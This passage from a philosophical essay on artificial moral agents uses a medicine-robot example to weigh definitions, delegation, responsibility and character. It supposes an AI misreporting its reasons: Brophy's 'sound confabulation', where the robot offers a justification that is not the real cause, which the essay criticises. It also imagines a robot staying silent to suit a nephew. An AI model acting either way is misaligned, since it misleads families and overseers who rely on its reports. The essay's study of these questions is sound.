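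Engineers also need to specify conformity, but the definition omits most of the details they would need. For the medicine robot, they would have to add which homes and drugs it must handle, which refusals it should report, and how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable.

How much moral freedom a robot should have depends on its domain. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Adam Poulsen wants care robots to have "limited moral freedom", so that they can adapt to a patient's values only in situations their designers have chosen beforehand. He doesn't want surgical robots to make ethical decisions at all, because changing plans during an operation could injure the patient. Both robots could meet the minimal definition, so a hospital has to specify which kind it wants.

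### Deciding what to deploy

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models are not moral agents and argues that this need not prevent their use. He asks whether a system reliably does what a human moral agent would do, and whether people can correct it and have good reason to trust it. He compares such a system to an actor playing a virtuous person, and finds this acceptable as long as the actor reliably behaves as that person would.

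This seems right for the medicine robot. If it handles refusals well, its patients are safer whether or not it understands anything. Formosa and Ryan point out that good behaviour here requires more than safety when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse his medicine. They conclude that such cases may require a machine that makes moral judgements. But the fixed-rule robot balances safety and freedom correctly for the four drugs in the original example, because its makers worked out the balance in advance. These cases show that the standard of behaviour must include more than safety, but a machine needs to reason only if its makers can't work out the answers beforehand.

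Brophy's ten criteria for language models in moral roles include agreement with widely accepted moral principles, resistance to manipulation, and corrigibility, which means that people can correct the system when it goes wrong. Corrigibility is valuable in a product because its makers may have chosen the wrong standard, but it is less clearly a feature of a good moral agent. A conscientious nurse would not let the nephew who wants his inheritance retrain her to keep quiet, but a robot that accepted everyone's corrections would let him retrain it. Brophy also wants systems to keep their values, so someone has to decide whose corrections count.

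Brophy is less convincing about explanations. He accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which a system gives a good justification for its decision that isn't the real cause. Suppose the man refuses his insulin, and the robot reports this because he raised his voice, but says it did so because missing insulin is dangerous. His daughter would accept that explanation and wrongly expect a report the next time he refused quietly. Brophy thinks such explanations help people find faults, but this one would hide the fact that the robot was reacting to the man's raised voice.

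### Delegating moral decisions

Good behaviour may not be enough when a machine takes over a decision that a person would otherwise have made. In an example of Semler's, an executive called Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but she has no time to work it out, and her company allows her to delegate. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or ask an AI system. The coin is unreliable, but by stipulation, the assistant and the AI system would both choose the right person and give good reasons. Semler argues that Camilla should still not use the AI system:

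1. Some events ought to be moral actions, and choosing whom to dismiss is one of them.
2. Only a moral agent can perform a moral action.
3. Existing AI systems are not moral agents, so they merely behave.
4. It is wrong to replace something that ought to be a moral action with mere behaviour.
5. So it is wrong for Camilla to leave the choice to the AI system.

Part of the case for the fourth step concerns Fabiana, the employee who loses her job. If the assistant chose her unfairly, he wronged her, and she can demand an apology or compensation. An AI system can harm her but, like a storm, cannot wrong her. Semler argues that this is no improvement, because if nobody can violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision, nobody can respect it either. Similarly, someone who never makes promises never breaks one, but other people miss out on the promises. Fabiana could still complain that Camilla used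 an AI system, but her real complaint is about the dismissal.

The rest of the case concerns people like Camilla. Semler thinks moral action is valuable in itself, and that people who handed over all their moral decisions to AMAs would lose their moral skills and some of their connection with others. Formosa and Ryan agree that losing moral skills is a danger, especially in care work, but see it as a reason to limit what we hand over, not to avoid AMAs altogether.

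The claim about rights is doubtful, because depositors' right to their money isn't trivial just because no thief can open the vault. Semler could answer that Camilla owes Fabiana a fair decision, which is more than leaving her alone. But Camilla may have decided fairly if she chose a method she had good reason to trust. People often act through devices. If a company sets a machine to open private letters, the senders can complain that the company opened their letters, not merely that it bought the machine. Similarly, Fabiana can say that Camilla dismissed her unfairly, whatever Camilla used to make the choice.

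The argument is stronger where people want a hearing as well as a correct result. Suppose the nurse used to talk with the man before deciding whether to override his refusal, and the robot now decides. Even if all its reports are right, he has lost a conversation with someone who could take his side. But often the robot replaces nobody. If he refuses a dose at three in the morning, no nurse would have known about it, so no moral action has been lost. Poulsen's case for care robots likewise starts from the shortage of carers.

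Semler accepts many exceptions. People may delegate decisions when little is at stake for those affected, or when those affected agree to it, as long as the person delegating still makes enough moral decisions, including difficult ones. An AI-assisted calendar is acceptable, and presumably so is a robot that handles refusals of vitamin tablets. Refusals of insulin are a harder case because so much is at stake, but they are also where a robot more reliable than the nurse would save the most lives. Camilla's assistant and AI system are equally accurate, so the example doesn't show how many extra mistakes we should accept to keep a person in charge.

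A machine might not qualify for every role even if it were a real moral agent. Semler suggests that when a soldier is sent on a possibly fatal mission, it would matter whether the commander is human, even if the alternative were an artificial moral agent that lacked only consciousness.

### Assigning responsibility

Questions of responsibility usually arise after a machine has failed to conform. Suppose the medicine robot fails to notice that the man has refused his insulin, and he dies. Its record of 99.9% correct decisions may help to show that its makers were careful, but it doesn't show that the robot can be responsible for his death. So we shouldn't use conformity to decide whether to blame a machine. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), we can require AI systems to conform to human norms without giving them the moral status or responsibility of people, and responsibility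 must remain with those who develop and use them.

Sometimes no individual is fully responsible. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can deal with this, and cite a proposal that all users of self-driving cars pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks to others. They acknowledge that this would not satisfy people who want someone punished. A similar scheme could compensate the man's family whether or not anybody called the robot an AMA.

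In this context the label can do harm. Reiter and colleagues cite evidence that people who think an AI system caused harm intentionally often blame the system as well as its makers. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a related risk in government, where officials who mistake a program for a moral agent may leave it to explain decisions that the organisation ought to explain. The paper concludes that design choices which make this mistake more likely, including choices about how to classify AI systems, are themselves moral acts. On that view, a manufacturer makes a moral choice when it calls its robot a moral agent merely because the robot behaves well.

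### Motive and character

Herzog fears that definitions based on outputs encourage people to ignore motives and character. One of his examples is a "moral replica", an assistant that copies a chief executive's moral views so that she can handle more decisions. An outsider might not be able to tell its decisions from hers.

A definition probably has little to do with this. Engineers have talked about computer "memory" for decades, and people still know that it differs from human memory. The causes Herzog describes are mainly economic, such as the mass use of identical systems and the pressure to save time, and they could arise whatever researchers called the systems. The same is true of his prediction, which he admits is speculative, that people will discuss moral questions with each other less.

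Herzog also argues that character helps us predict what someone will do in situations nobody has faced before, so anyone who wants safe machines should look at more than their outputs. A defender of the minimal definition can agree, because character matters here as evidence of future behaviour. But people value character for other reasons too. A patient may want a nurse who cares about him even if an indifferent nurse would treat him exactly the same way.

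### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe would stop searching for necessary and sufficient conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency. One of their reasons is that many participants in the debate use different concepts, and so disagree less than they think.

For the medicine robot, their question becomes several smaller ones. Should the nurse act on its reports without checking them? Should it be free to call an ambulance? Should the family expect it to justify itself, or accept an apology from it? The answers may differ, and Behdadi and Munthe would base them on ethical considerations, such as the value of the robot's work and the harm it could do. They suggest that very advanced machines might gradually gain a larger role, as children do when they grow up.

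They acknowledge what they call a demarcation problem. Any criterion that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and one that includes all those people may let in some machines. For example, if a participant must be able to explain its decisions in words, the language-model robot may qualify while a man who lost his speech to a stroke does not.

Semler replies that disagreement about the conditions for moral agency is a reason to do more work on those conditions. She also distrusts approaches that start from our relationships with machines, because a cute robot could win people over more easily than an equally capable grey box. Her first point is fair, and the new questions still depend on conditions, since the best reason not to ask the fixed-rule robot to justify itself is that it can't weigh reasons. But Behdadi and Munthe's approach allows different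 conditions for different practices, which is an advantage over a single definition.

### Adding conditions one at a time

Someone who wants a single definition can strengthen the minimal one in steps. Each row of the table keeps all the conditions above it.

| Added condition | What the medicine robot must do | Examples of what it excludes | Is it still a definition by behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
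| Morally significant domain | Face refusals where a different response would wrong someone | Living-room thermostat | Yes |
| Reliability in unfamiliar situations | Cope with drugs its makers never considered | Fixed-rule robot | Yes |
| Non-accidental conformity | Behave well because of something connected with what makes the behaviour right | Robot that seeks only the nurse's approval and happens to have a good nurse | Only if "accidental" just means "easily upset" |
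| Sensitivity to moral features | Detect danger and the man's wishes, and vary its decision with them | Cash machine, duty-weigher | Yes, taken by itself, if varying the decision is enough |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Treat those features as reasons, and reconsider when someone gives it a better one | Possibly the language-model robot | No |

Adding a morally significant domain to the definition is easy, but someone has to say which responses would wrong people, and the man and his daughter may disagree about which ones do.

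Reliability in unfamiliar situations takes more work to establish. A high overall success rate can hide failures with new drugs just as it can with insulin, so the robot's makers need a separate success rate for unfamiliar cases. They also have to decide how unfamiliar those cases should be, since no machine or person copes with everything and no finite test can cover every case.

The third condition may make the definition depend on more than behaviour. If "non-accidental" means only that small changes in the situation would not upset the robot's good conduct, the condition adds little to reliability. On a stronger reading, whether a robot qualifies also depends on why it behaves well. Two robots could then behave identically in every situation they could actually face, yet only one would qualify, because the other cares only about approval. The stronger reading also needs a rule on whether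 the makers' good intentions count, since if they do, even a cash machine conforms non-accidentally.

Requiring sensitivity to moral features excludes the duty-weigher, which depends on a harm score that someone else supplies. It also excludes a cash machine, which responds to the customer's balance but pays out just as promptly when a robber stands behind her with a knife. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that an observer can't tell from a self-driving car's path whether the car recognised a dilemma. Examiners would therefore have to vary the facts and watch many decisions. Snoswell and colleagues' criticism of existing tests implies that the examiners also should not pick out the relevant facts for the machine.

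Definitions of "moral competence" differ in how much sensitivity they require. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is close to the minimal definition. In his interview with UAB Reporter, May also requires that morally relevant considerations produce the behaviour.

Reasons-responsiveness goes further because it concerns how the machine treats the features it detects. The approval-seeking robot might detect danger perfectly but treat it only as a sign of what will please the nurse. This condition comes closest to what philosophers want from a moral agent, but it is the hardest to check. Keshet denies that language models are guided by reasons, so on his view the condition would exclude every robot that runs on one.

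None of these additions would make the definition include the poisoner, or the robot that works out that it should report the refusal but keeps quiet for the nephew. Adding conditions can only make a definition narrower, and the requirement of reliable good behaviour already excludes them both. To include them, we would have to replace that requirement with the ability to respond to moral reasons, whether or not the agent does so. The nephew's robot could then qualify and the cash machine would not, so the definition would be of little use to a hospital deciding which machines are safe to buy.
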